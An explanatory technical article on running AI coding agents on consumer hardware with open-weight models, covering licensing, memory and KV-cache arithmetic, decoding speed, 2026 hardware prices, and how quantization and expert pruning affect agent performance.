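# Running capable AI agents on consumer hardware: open-weight models and their distance from commercial systems

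## What does it mean to run an AI agent on your own machine?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps. A language model works out each step, and ordinary software carries it out. The model usually runs in a data centre operated by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and people pay to use it over the internet. Running an agent locally means running the model itself on a laptop or desktop that the user owns.

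Commercial agents already run partly on the user's machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a program that opens files and runs commands on the user's computer, and only the model runs in a data centre. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, says a fully local set-up needs a model file, an inference engine (the program that loads the file and does the arithmetic) and a harness (the program that gives the model instructions and tools and calls it in a loop). On a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory, Boykis paired Google's Gemma 4 model with an engine called LM Studio and a harness called Pi. This set-up turned a one-file Python script into a project of five or six modules, a task Boykis had thought beyond local models half a year earlier.

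### The model

A model file consists almost entirely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's output. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026 for long agent tasks, has 27 billion of them. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computation has two stages. During prefill, the model processes many input tokens at once. During decoding, it generates output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

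Some models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, are "dense", meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Others are mixtures of experts, in which a small component called a router selects a few of many parallel blocks, the experts, for each token, as Raschka explains. The parameters used to compute a token are called active parameters, and they can be a small share of the total. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, according to Raschka's table *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. Roughly, the total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number of active parameters determines how fast it can generate text.

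### One bug, several rounds

Suppose someone reports that a small calendar program rejects every event on 29 February. The program's owner gives the bug report to a coding agent and asks for a fix.

The harness begins by assembling the model's input. In the design described in Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, this contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a summary of the project (its folders, recent changes, any notes on how to run the tests) and then the user's request. The model responds with a short structured request to search the project for the function that checks dates.

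So far the model has only produced text. The harness checks whether the tool exists, whether the arguments make sense, whether the path lies inside the project and whether the owner has to approve the action. If everything passes, it runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. In the next round the model requests the file, and the harness adds its contents to the input too. The model then requests an edit that makes the function accept 29 February in any year divisible by four, and the harness writes the change to disk.

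The model next requests a test run. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of slides from the University of Texas, gives "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" as an example of the output. In the calendar program, the two failures might be the tests for 1900 and 2100, which are divisible by four but are not leap years. The output goes back to the model as input, the model writes a second edit with the rule for centuries, and this time all sixteen tests pass. The model then writes a summary for the owner instead of another tool request, and the loop stops.

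The agent's input grows each round as file contents, search results and test logs pile up, and Raschka considers coding agents more prone to this than ordinary chat. A good harness shortens long outputs, summarises older steps and removes repeated copies of the same file. It also keeps the opening part of the input unchanged between rounds so that the engine can reuse its earlier processing of that part. Even so, an agent typically reads far more than it writes, which is a drawback on a home machine. Mistakes also do more harm than in a chat, where a person can simply correct a slightly wrong answer. When an agent makes a wrong edit, the error becomes part of what the model works from in the next round.

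A home user can use a harness as good as anyone else's. Qwen ran many of its coding tests of the 27-billion-parameter model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. A local agent differs from a commercial one mostly in the model and the machine it runs on.

### What makers give away

A model can run at home only if its maker lets people download its parameters, called weights. Models that allow this are called open-weight. The leading Claude and GPT models are closed, so customers can send them text and receive text but cannot download the weights.

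"Open source" is a stronger term than "open weight", though companies and journalists often use it for both. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves it for models whose makers also publish the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model or study how it was made. The research institute Ai2 does this with its OLMo models, while Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Such openness is rare among the models that most people download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. The weights are enough to run an agent, but the training data and code matter to those who want to check what went into a model or build it again.

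Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek's models come under MIT, and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Other makers write their own terms. One of Lambert's examples is the licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. That clause will never apply to a person with one computer, but restrictions on use might. The terms of Google's first three Gemma generations, for example, allowed the company to restrict use remotely. Lambert adds that courts have not tested much of this.

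The licence of the particular model matters because makers sometimes change their terms between releases. Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Tencent released the August 2026 preview of Hy4 under Apache 2.0 but used its own licence for the November release.

### From LLaMA to the split of 2026

Open language models existed before 2023, but running them at home became popular that year. Meta released LLaMA in February, and in March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, an inference engine that could run it on an ordinary laptop. The results were weak. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* puts the largest Llama 2 at 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 on a composite of four benchmarks, with each era's best score set to 100.

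In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models that August. The smaller one, with 21 billion parameters, was the first local model whose answers Boykis felt much less need to check against a commercial model's. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that by February 2026 the open models people argued about were all Chinese, whereas they had once almost always been Meta's.

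Open-weight models diverged in size during 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) called it by far the largest open-weight model. Meanwhile, several developers released models for coding and agent work with about 30 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of Kimi K3's size. Some models fall in between, such as one in Nvidia's Nemotron line with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active.

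### The machines

Memory mainly determines which of these models a person can run, because the processor needs quick access to the whole model. Consumer hardware falls into three tiers.

Ordinary laptops have 16 to 24 GB of memory, which the model has to share with the operating system and other open programs. High-end gaming graphics cards have 24 to 32 GB of their own. *How much VRAM do you need for a local LLM?* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends a card with 16 GB for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and 24 GB for compressed models of 27 to 32 billion, provided the text stays fairly short. It recommends 32 GB for long documents and coding sessions. Since an agent's input keeps growing, models of around 30 billion parameters are at the limit of what a gaming card can run.

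The consumer machines with the most memory have 64 to 128 GB, shared between the main processor and the graphics processor. Apple's *Mac Studio* reaches 128 GB with the M5 Max chip. In November 2026, Asus, Dell and MSI began selling small desktops built on Nvidia's RTX Spark, also with up to 128 GB. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) presents them as dedicated computers for agents that stay on all day. These machines are expensive for consumer hardware. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) found US prices for 128 GB machines ranging from $3,499.99 to $7,901.

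Consumer hardware does not include a graphics card with 96 GB of memory, a server with several cards, or the biggest version of the Mac Studio, whose M5 Ultra chip can have 512 GB of shared memory.

### Two meanings of "frontier-class"

Apple advertises the Mac Studio as putting "frontier-class AI models right on a user's desk". The frontier is the best performance of any publicly available model at a given date, but the phrase doesn't specify a date.

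Running a capable AI agent on your own machine can mean matching a fixed target, the best model of some past month. The question is then how long home computers take to catch up with that model. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less, a result listed on its *Open-weight models* page. If that pace holds, home computers will eventually be able to match any past frontier model.

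The phrase can also mean today's best model, which changes as new models are released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the distance on 3 December 2026. The strongest open-weight model of any size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 was by then ahead of both. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would not fit in the memory of the 512 GB Mac, let alone a consumer machine. Models that fit on home machines are a subset of open-weight models, so they cannot be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model, and they are probably a good deal further behind.

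Which meaning matters depends on the work. Once a local model can fix the leap-year bug, the owner of the calendar program doesn't need to care, for that job, how much better the newest closed model has become. Those improvements do matter to a software firm whose competitors rent the newest model. Lambert writes that costs fall enormously once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

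Published comparisons often set the target for open models through their choice of rival, without discussing that choice. Qwen's table for its 27-billion-parameter model compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading closed models of the spring. The small model trails Opus 73.0 to 78.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agent work at the command line. It leads 61.7 to 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests software repairs, although Qwen ran its own model on a corrected version of that test and took the Opus figure from Anthropic's report. Against a target fixed in the spring, these are remarkable results for a model that can run on a gaming card. The table does not include Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, two months before Qwen published the comparison.

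## How much memory and speed does an agent need?

Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for any home machine, while Qwen3.8-27B just about fits on a gaming card. Anyone can work out whether a model will fit from its published description before downloading it. The memory has to hold the model's weights and a second store of data that grows as the agent works. It also has to deliver this data to the processor quickly enough for the agent to finish in a reasonable time.

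### Fitting the weights

The memory that the weights take up depends on how many there are and how many bits the file uses for each:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train and publish models at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, Qwen3.8-27B needs 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory, more than any gaming card has. At 4 bits, it would need 13.5 GB.

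Real files are somewhat larger. In *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, bartowski offers more than two dozen compressed versions of the model for home use. The uncompressed file is 54.66 GB, the 8-bit version 29.12 GB and the recommended 4-bit version 17.77 GB. The 4-bit version averages a little over 5 bits per parameter because it also contains scaling factors and stores some parts of the model more precisely. Microsoft's 4-bit version is roughly 18 GB.

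bartowski advises choosing a file 1 to 2 GB smaller than the graphics card's memory. By that rule the recommended version needs a card with at least 20 GB, which in practice means 24. The owner of a 16 GB card would have to choose a file of about 14 GB, and bartowski rates the files of that size as low or medium-low in quality.

### The KV cache

To generate a token, a language model compares it with the tokens before it. In each layer that does this (a layer is one of the model's successive processing stages), every earlier token has a "key", which the model uses to judge how relevant the token is, and a "value", the information the token contributes. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the engine stores them. This store is the KV cache, and each token adds the same amount to it:

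cache per token in bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Each layer makes several comparisons in parallel, using separate sets of keys and values called heads. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Qwen's description of the 27-billion-parameter model supplies the figures. The model has 64 layers, but only 16 of them keep a growing cache. The other 48 compress what came before into a fixed amount of data, which stays the same size however long the text gets. The 16 remaining layers have 4 key-value heads each, with a head dimension of 256. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number:

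2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB per token

A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is about 1.07 GB. A text of 65,536 tokens (64K) therefore needs 4 GiB of cache. The longest text the model can handle without special settings is 262,144 tokens, which needs 16 GiB, nearly as much as the compressed weights. If all 64 layers kept this kind of cache, a text of that length would need 64 GiB.

The formula agrees with Microsoft's limit for a 24 GB card. Meswani (2026), in *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, says that such a card can run the 4-bit model with up to 64K tokens, and that cards with 32 GB or more can go up to the full 262K. Graphics memory is measured in binary units, so a "24 GB" card has 24 GiB, or 25.8 GB. At 64K tokens, the weights take 18 GB and the cache 4.3 GB, which leaves about 3.5 GB for the engine's other work and the display. Twice as much text would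 bring the weights and cache to 26.6 GB, which would not fit.

The claim about 32 GB cards holds only if the cache is compressed. The weights and a full-length 16-bit cache take 35.2 GB, and the card has 34.4 GB (32 GiB). Microsoft's engine, Foundry Local, compresses the cache, and at 8 bits per number the total drops to 26.6 GB. By the same arithmetic, a 24 GB card with an 8-bit cache should have room for 128K tokens, twice what Microsoft promises. Foundry Local also runs a small helper model to speed up decoding, and the memory this model needs may explain Microsoft's lower figure.

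### Decoding

To generate one token, the processor needs every active parameter. The weights are far too big for the small, very fast memory inside the processor chip, so they have to come from the main or graphics memory again for each token. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

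Nvidia's specifications give its RTX 5090 gaming card 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so the card has to read essentially the whole 17.77 GB file for each token. The ceiling is 1,792 ÷ 17.77, or about 101 tokens per second. (It is really a few per cent higher, since the model looks up only one row of its large vocabulary table for each input token.)

The processor also has to read the KV cache to generate each token. After 64K tokens of text, it reads an extra 4.3 GB for each new token, which lowers the ceiling to about 81 tokens per second. An agent therefore slows down as its history grows, even on a card with memory to spare.

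The formula also shows why fitting the whole model on the card matters so much. Suppose someone runs the uncompressed 54.66 GB file on an RTX 5090, with 32 GB on the card and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory, which typically delivers about 90 GB/s on a desktop. Reading the part on the card takes 18 milliseconds per token, but reading the other 23 GB takes about 250. The model can therefore generate at most 4 tokens per second, compared with 33 if the card could hold everything. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, says that a model too big for both kinds of memory combined can still run from disk, but much more slowly.

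### Prefill

Bandwidth matters much less during prefill, because the engine already has the whole input. It can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens before fetching the next block. Each token still needs its own arithmetic, roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which comes to 54 billion operations for Qwen3.8-27B.

The RTX 5090 can perform about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. The arithmetic for one token thus takes about a quarter of a millisecond, while reading the weights takes ten. When the card decodes for a single user, its arithmetic units are idle about 97% of the time. If it processes 40 tokens together, the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading. With more tokens than that, arithmetic becomes the limit:

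input tokens per second ≤ operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

For this card and model, the limit is about 3,900 tokens per second. It is lower for long inputs because the model also has to compare each token with all those before it. With these comparisons included, the minimum time is 21 seconds for an input of 64K tokens and a little over two minutes for one of 262,144 tokens. Lower-precision arithmetic, which recent cards support, can shorten these times.

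Commercial services batch requests to use the arithmetic capacity that sits idle during decoding. They read the weights once to compute the next token for many users. A home user running one agent has no other requests to batch. Running several agents at once would help, and Foundry Local supports it, but each agent needs memory for its own KV cache.

A single agent can use some of the idle arithmetic capacity through speculative decoding. A small "drafter" model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process input. The card still can't read the weights more than about 100 times per second, but each reading can yield several tokens if the predictions are right. Meswani describes this technique as "breaking through the memory-bandwidth ceiling". Qwen3.8-27B comes with extra layers that can act as the drafter.

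### The same sums for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) and has the same 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 TB, which would require 44 RTX 5090 cards or eleven 128 GB desktops. The scaling factors bring the total closer to 1.5 TB, and processing text takes additional memory.

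Kimi K3.1 Pro needs too much memory for consumer hardware, but speed is less of an obstacle. According to Moonshot's description of *Kimi K3*, the router selects only 16 of 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active. At 4 bits, generating a token means reading 52 GB. That is only about three times as much data as Qwen3.8-27B reads per token from its 4-bit file, although Kimi K3.1 Pro has about a hundred times as many parameters. With the RTX 5090's bandwidth and enough memory, it could reach 34 tokens per second, which is quite usable.

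Reading the model from disk as it runs would be too slow. The fastest consumer drives read about 14 GB/s, so fetching 52 GB for each token would take almost four seconds, and a thousand-token answer would take about an hour. Keeping the most frequently used parts in memory would help only somewhat, because the router can choose different experts for every token.

### Why agents need more than chatbots

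A short chat needs little memory or time. A 200-token question and a 500-token answer add about 46 MB to Qwen3.8-27B's cache, and an RTX 5090 could finish the exchange in five or six seconds. An agent's history, by contrast, can reach tens of thousands of tokens.

If an agent needs 40 rounds and each adds 1,500 tokens, its history grows to 60,000 tokens. If the engine reprocessed the entire history each round, it would process 1.23 million tokens in total, which would take an RTX 5090 more than five minutes even at its maximum prefill speed. With prefix caching, the engine keeps the KV cache from the previous round and processes only the new text, which cuts the total to 60,000 tokens, or about 15 seconds.

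But if the harness removes an old test log from the middle of the history, the engine has to reprocess everything after that point. The owner of a small machine therefore has to choose between keeping a long history, which fills memory, and shortening it, which takes time.

The same choice comes up with the reasoning that models such as Qwen3.8-27B write, often at length, before they answer or call a tool. Many programs hide this text from the user, but by default Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning from earlier rounds stays in the history. Qwen says this helps the model make consistent decisions and makes better use of the KV cache. Unsloth notes that it also uses more tokens.

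Reasoning is slow on a home machine because the model generates it one token at a time. At 101 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds before the agent does anything visible. For agent tasks, Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, which would take at least 43 minutes on an RTX 5090. Most steps need far less. Users can choose a lower reasoning effort, but Qwen warns that this doesn't always save time, since a model that reasons too little may fail and have to try again.

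These memory and speed limits affect how to read the model's test scores. Qwen gave the model a 256K-token window in several coding tests, including SWE-bench Pro, and allowed up to eight hours per task in one of its own tests. By Microsoft's figures, a 24 GB card allows a quarter of that window. This may make no difference on short tasks, but on long ones the harness will have to discard or summarise material that would still have fit in the window Qwen used.

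### Three machines

The table shows how much memory size and bandwidth can differ, using one example from each tier of consumer hardware. The ceilings are for the 17.77 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B with an almost empty cache.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Decoding ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch MacBook Pro with M5 chip | 24 GB, shared | 153 GB/s | $1,999 at launch, October 2025 | 9 tokens/s |
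| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | about $5,000 or more, card only, September 2026 | 101 tokens/s |
| Desktop with AMD's Strix Halo chip | 128 GB, shared | 256 GB/s | $3,499.99, late 2026 | 14 tokens/s |

The laptop can barely hold the model, whose weights leave about 8 GB for the operating system, the cache and every other program. A 9-billion-parameter model compressed to the same degree would take up about 6 GB and could reach 26 tokens per second, so it suits this machine much better.

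The Strix Halo desktop has four times the memory of the RTX 5090 and costs less, even though its price includes the rest of the computer. But it has only a seventh of the bandwidth. At 14 tokens per second, those 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost twelve minutes. Its prefill is slower too. The chip can do at most about 59 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 64K tokens of input would take well over a minute.

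A mixture-of-experts model makes better use of such a machine. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB at 4 bits, too much for the gaming card, but it reads only about 2.6 GB of weights per token. It can therefore generate at most about 100 tokens per second on the Strix Halo desktop, roughly the same as the limit for Qwen3.8-27B on the RTX 5090.

### Memory prices in 2026

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at an official US price of $1,999. By September 2026 it cost at least $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. In Germany the cheapest one cost over €5,200, about two and a half times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). The card also became hard to find, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* describes third-party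 sellers asking up to $9,500, though some buyers may have paid less.

The prices of cheaper cards then rose too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries, found in early November that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. In the United States, the entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in a month.

Much of the pressure on memory prices comes from data centres, which need the same kind of memory, so the boom in commercial AI makes it more expensive to run AI at home. Manufacturers of DRAM, the working memory in computers and graphics cards, have moved production towards servers, where demand and profits are higher. The newest graphics memory, GDDR7, competes for the same advanced production lines, according to research by the Taiwanese firm TrendForce reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇,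 2026).

Contract prices for DRAM, which large buyers such as computer makers pay, rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third. TrendForce, drawing on press reports, put the fourth-quarter increase at about 20%, according to the Chinese finance site 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, these increases mean that prices about tripled between the first quarter and the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce's own fourth-quarter forecast for ordinary DRAM was lower, at 10 to 15%, which would put prices at about 2.8 times their first-quarter level. Shop prices don't follow contract prices exactly, but computer makers eventually have to pass on much of the cost.

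DRAM prices will probably keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to an increase of 8 to 31% over the year. Buyers may also struggle to get memory at all. Industry sources quoted in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expected the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50% less DRAM for the next two to three quarters.

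## How far can a trained model be compressed before it fails as an agent?

Nearly every model that people run at home is a compressed copy. The most common method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Another method, pruning, deletes parts of the model. Both make the model somewhat worse, though the loss from 4-bit quantization is usually too small to notice on short questions. But an agent's errors carry over into later steps, so a compressed model that answers well in chat may still fail at long tasks.

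### Rounding four weights

Suppose four neighbouring weights in a model are 0.70, −0.32, 0.12 and 0.04. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, and a simple scheme uses 15 of them, the integers from −7 to 7. The quantizing program divides the largest weight by 7, which gives a scale of 0.1. It then divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer and stores the result. When the model runs, the engine multiplies the integers by the scale to recover approximate weights.

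| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Restored (× 0.1) | Only −1, 0 or 1 | Restored (× 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 4 bits, only the smallest weight becomes zero, and the others are accurate to within 0.02. If the only available values are −1, 0 and 1, a scale of 0.70 preserves the largest weight but turns the other three into zero. A scale of 0.50 would keep the second weight from becoming zero, storing it as −0.50, but would also reduce the largest to 0.50.

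The scale takes up memory too:

bits per weight = bits per integer + 16 ÷ weights per scale

If 32 weights share one 16-bit scale, "4-bit" storage takes 4 + 16 ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per weight. With 128 weights per scale, it takes 4.125. The larger group saves memory but is more vulnerable to outliers, because one unusually large weight sets the scale for all the others. If the first weight in the example were 7.00 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 1.0, and the other three weights would round to zero even at 4 bits.

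### Reducing the damage

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so an error in one weight does no harm if an error in another cancels it. GPTQ, a widely used compression method, first runs sample text through the model to find which inputs tend to occur together. It then rounds the weights one column at a time, each time adjusting the weights not yet rounded to make up for the error.

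Suppose the inputs to the third and fourth weights are always equal. The two weights, 0.12 and 0.04, then act like a single weight of 0.16. Plain rounding turns them into 0.10 and 0, a total of 0.10. GPTQ rounds 0.12 to 0.10 and adds the missing 0.02 to the fourth weight, which becomes 0.06 and rounds up to 0.10. The total is now 0.20, which is closer to 0.16.

Another popular method, AWQ, protects the weights that most influence the output, which are often those with large inputs. If the fourth weight, 0.04, has a large input, AWQ might multiply the weight by 5 before rounding and have the engine divide the input by 5. The weight becomes 0.20, which the 4-bit scheme stores exactly, so the layer gets the effect of 0.04 instead of 0. The other weights round as before because 0.70 is still the largest in the group.

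Some parts of a model also tolerate rounding better than others. GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, allows a file to mix precisions, and the people who make these files usually keep the vocabulary tables and other sensitive parts at more bits, so a file's label can mislead. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) found that Unsloth's "2-bit" files of Qwen3-14B store between 2.42 and 3.12 bits per parameter. The paper's method estimates how much an error in each layer would hurt the model's predictions and assigns bits accordingly. On Qwen3-1.7B, limited to an average of two bits per weight, it restricted three quarters of the weights to the values −1, 0 and 1 and stored about a fifth at 3 bits each.

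Training can repair some of the damage caused by rounding. In quantization-aware training, the program computes the model's output with the rounded weights but also keeps a precise copy of each weight. Training adjusts the precise copies, and when one crosses a rounding boundary, the stored integer changes. For instance, if training raised a precise copy from 0.04 to 0.06, the integer would change from 0 to 1.

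Sukthanker and Cameron measured how much retraining helps a compressed model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The original Qwen3-1.7B solved 91.2%. After its weights were compressed to low-bit integers chosen by a careful search, it solved 14.8%. Retraining little more than the scales, with the integers unchanged, raised this to 47.5%. An even smaller version, trained further on long worked solutions, reached 73.0%. This last step took about two billion tokens of training, so most home users will depend on someone else to do it and publish the file.

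Developers can also prepare a model for low precision during its original training. OpenAI did this in the later stages of training gpt-oss, whose experts use a 4-bit format called MXFP4. In this format, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average. The 4-bit file is the standard release, so OpenAI's published scores apply to the version that people run at home.

Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 goes further and restricts its weights to −1, 0 and 1 from the start of training. Its name comes from the information in a choice among three values, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A model trained under this restriction can adapt to it, whereas rounding a finished model to three values erases most of its smaller weights at once, as in the example. Sukthanker and Cameron consider models trained this way competitive if the developer can afford enough training. The files are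 a bit larger than 1.58 bits per weight would imply. PrismML's three-valued version of Qwen3-1.7B stores each weight in 2 bits and takes up 2.15 bits per parameter with the scales included.

### Compressing the KV cache

Engines can round the KV cache the same way as the weights. But the keys and values don't exist until the model runs, so the engine has to round them as it goes and can't spend hours searching for the best integers.

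The other way to shrink the cache is to drop tokens that seem unimportant. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (Li, 2026) compared this with keeping more tokens at lower precision, using three reasoning models and a fixed amount of cache memory. Keeping more tokens gave higher accuracy in 17 of 18 settings. With the smallest cache, Qwen3-8B often failed to finish problems from AIME, a hard maths competition for American school students. When the engine only dropped tokens, 91% of attempts ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 40% when it stored more tokens at low precision.

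The best number of bits varied with the model and the amount of memory, and Li's method picks it by testing the model on 60 problems. All the tests were in maths and science. An agent may need to reproduce a file path exactly many rounds after reading it, which could be a harder test for a low-precision cache.

### Removing parts of a model

The most fine-grained form of pruning sets individual weights to zero. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang et al., 2025) describes the simplest rule, which keeps a weight only if its absolute value exceeds some threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would keep 0.70 and −0.32 from the example. Scattered zeros save less memory than expected because the file has to record where they are. Removing whole layers saves memory directly and speeds up decoding, but it affects everything the model does because every token passes through every layer.

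In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the experts, so deleting the others makes no difference to that token. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts hold 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Removing half of the experts would leave about 64 billion parameters, which would take up 36 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter.

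*REAP the Experts* (2025) introduced what has become a standard way to choose. REAP runs sample text through the model and gives each expert a score:

expert score = average of (router's weight for the expert × size of the expert's output)

REAP scores each expert by an average over only the tokens that the router sends to it. It deletes the experts with the lowest scores, and the router then chooses among those that remain. *REAP the Experts* found that this works better than merging similar experts, because a router can no longer control merged experts separately.

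REAP scores each expert on its own, though some experts usually work together. Tseng and colleagues developed a method called HOPE that also measures how much each pair contributes when the router selects both. With half the experts removed, HOPE beat REAP in every test on SWE-bench Pro, the software-repair benchmark, by 2.8 points on average and 6.1 at most.

All these methods judge experts by the sample text, so skills that the sample leaves out are likely to be lost first. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using a sample of mostly coding text. The model's score went from 89.0% to 89.6% on HumanEval+, a test of short Python functions, but fell from 77.2% to 72.8% on MBPP+, a similar but broader test. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, rose by 2% on code and by 131% on general conversation. Someone who wants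 a coding agent might accept that, but coding agents also have to understand bug reports written in ordinary language.

Pruning does damage beyond the loss of particular skills. When Jha removed three quarters of the experts, the model also failed more coding problems. If losing particular experts caused these failures, the original model should rely on the removed experts more for the problems the pruned model failed than for those it solved. The difference was only about one percentage point, and Jha concluded that heavy pruning mostly reduces the model's general capacity.

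The best way to choose which experts to remove also differs between models. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B, removing half the experts with REAP lowered the HumanEval+ score by 16.5 points, while choosing them by the total weight the router gave each expert lowered it by only 3.7. On Qwen, REAP worked well, and it kept working at deeper cuts where choosing by router weight broke the model. Such failures don't reliably show up in perplexity. After Jha removed half of a Qwen model's experts at random, it had lower perplexity on code than the original but scored 31.1% on HumanEval+.

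Jha also compared pruning and quantization at similar file sizes. The full Qwen model at 3 bits (17.1 GB) scored 77.5% on MBPP+, while the pruned, half-size model at 8 bits (19.75 GB) scored 72.8%. At around 13 GB, the pruned model at 5 bits scored 91.5% on HumanEval+, while one 2-bit version of the full model scored 84.8%. Jha therefore recommends quantizing down to 3 bits before pruning. The evidence for pruning rather than quantizing below 3 bits is weaker. Another 2-bit version of the same size scored 89.6% on HumanEval+, close enough to the pruned model's score that the difference could be chance, and MBPP+ scores didn't clearly favor either method.

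### Where the loss becomes large

Sukthanker and Cameron ran the same tests on many versions of Qwen3-1.7B and on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The last column of this table shows scores on single tool calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Version | Size | Bits per parameter | MATH-500 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 3.44 GB | 16 | 91.2 | 81.7 |
| "4-bit" GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 1.11 GB | 5.15 | 90.8 | 82.3 |
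| "3-bit" GGUF (Q3_K_M) | 0.94 GB | 4.37 | 84.3 | 80.6 |
| "2-bit" GGUF (Q2_K) | 0.78 GB | 3.62 | 41.9 | 54.5 |
| Smallest "2-bit" GGUF (UD-IQ2_XXS) | 0.61 GB | 2.82 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ThinkBit, with extra training | 0.52 GB | 2.42 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B at 8 bits | 0.64 GB | 8.6 | 76.0 | 72.9 |

The 4-bit file is practically as good as the original. The 3-bit file loses some of the model's reasoning ability, and the 2-bit files lose most of it and much of the ability to call tools. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) similarly found that 5-bit files of Llama-3.1-8B were about equal to the original and the 3-bit file was clearly worse, especially at reasoning.

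Larger models withstand compression better. With Sukthanker and Cameron's method, Qwen3-14B shrank from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB and still solved 94.8% of MATH-500, down from 97.5%. On the harder AIME problems, it dropped from 73.6% to 57.7%, so the easier test missed most of the damage. Multiple-choice tests miss even more. When they left out parts of their method, the average of seven such tests stayed within 1.5 points, while MATH-500 scores fell by 6 to 15 points.

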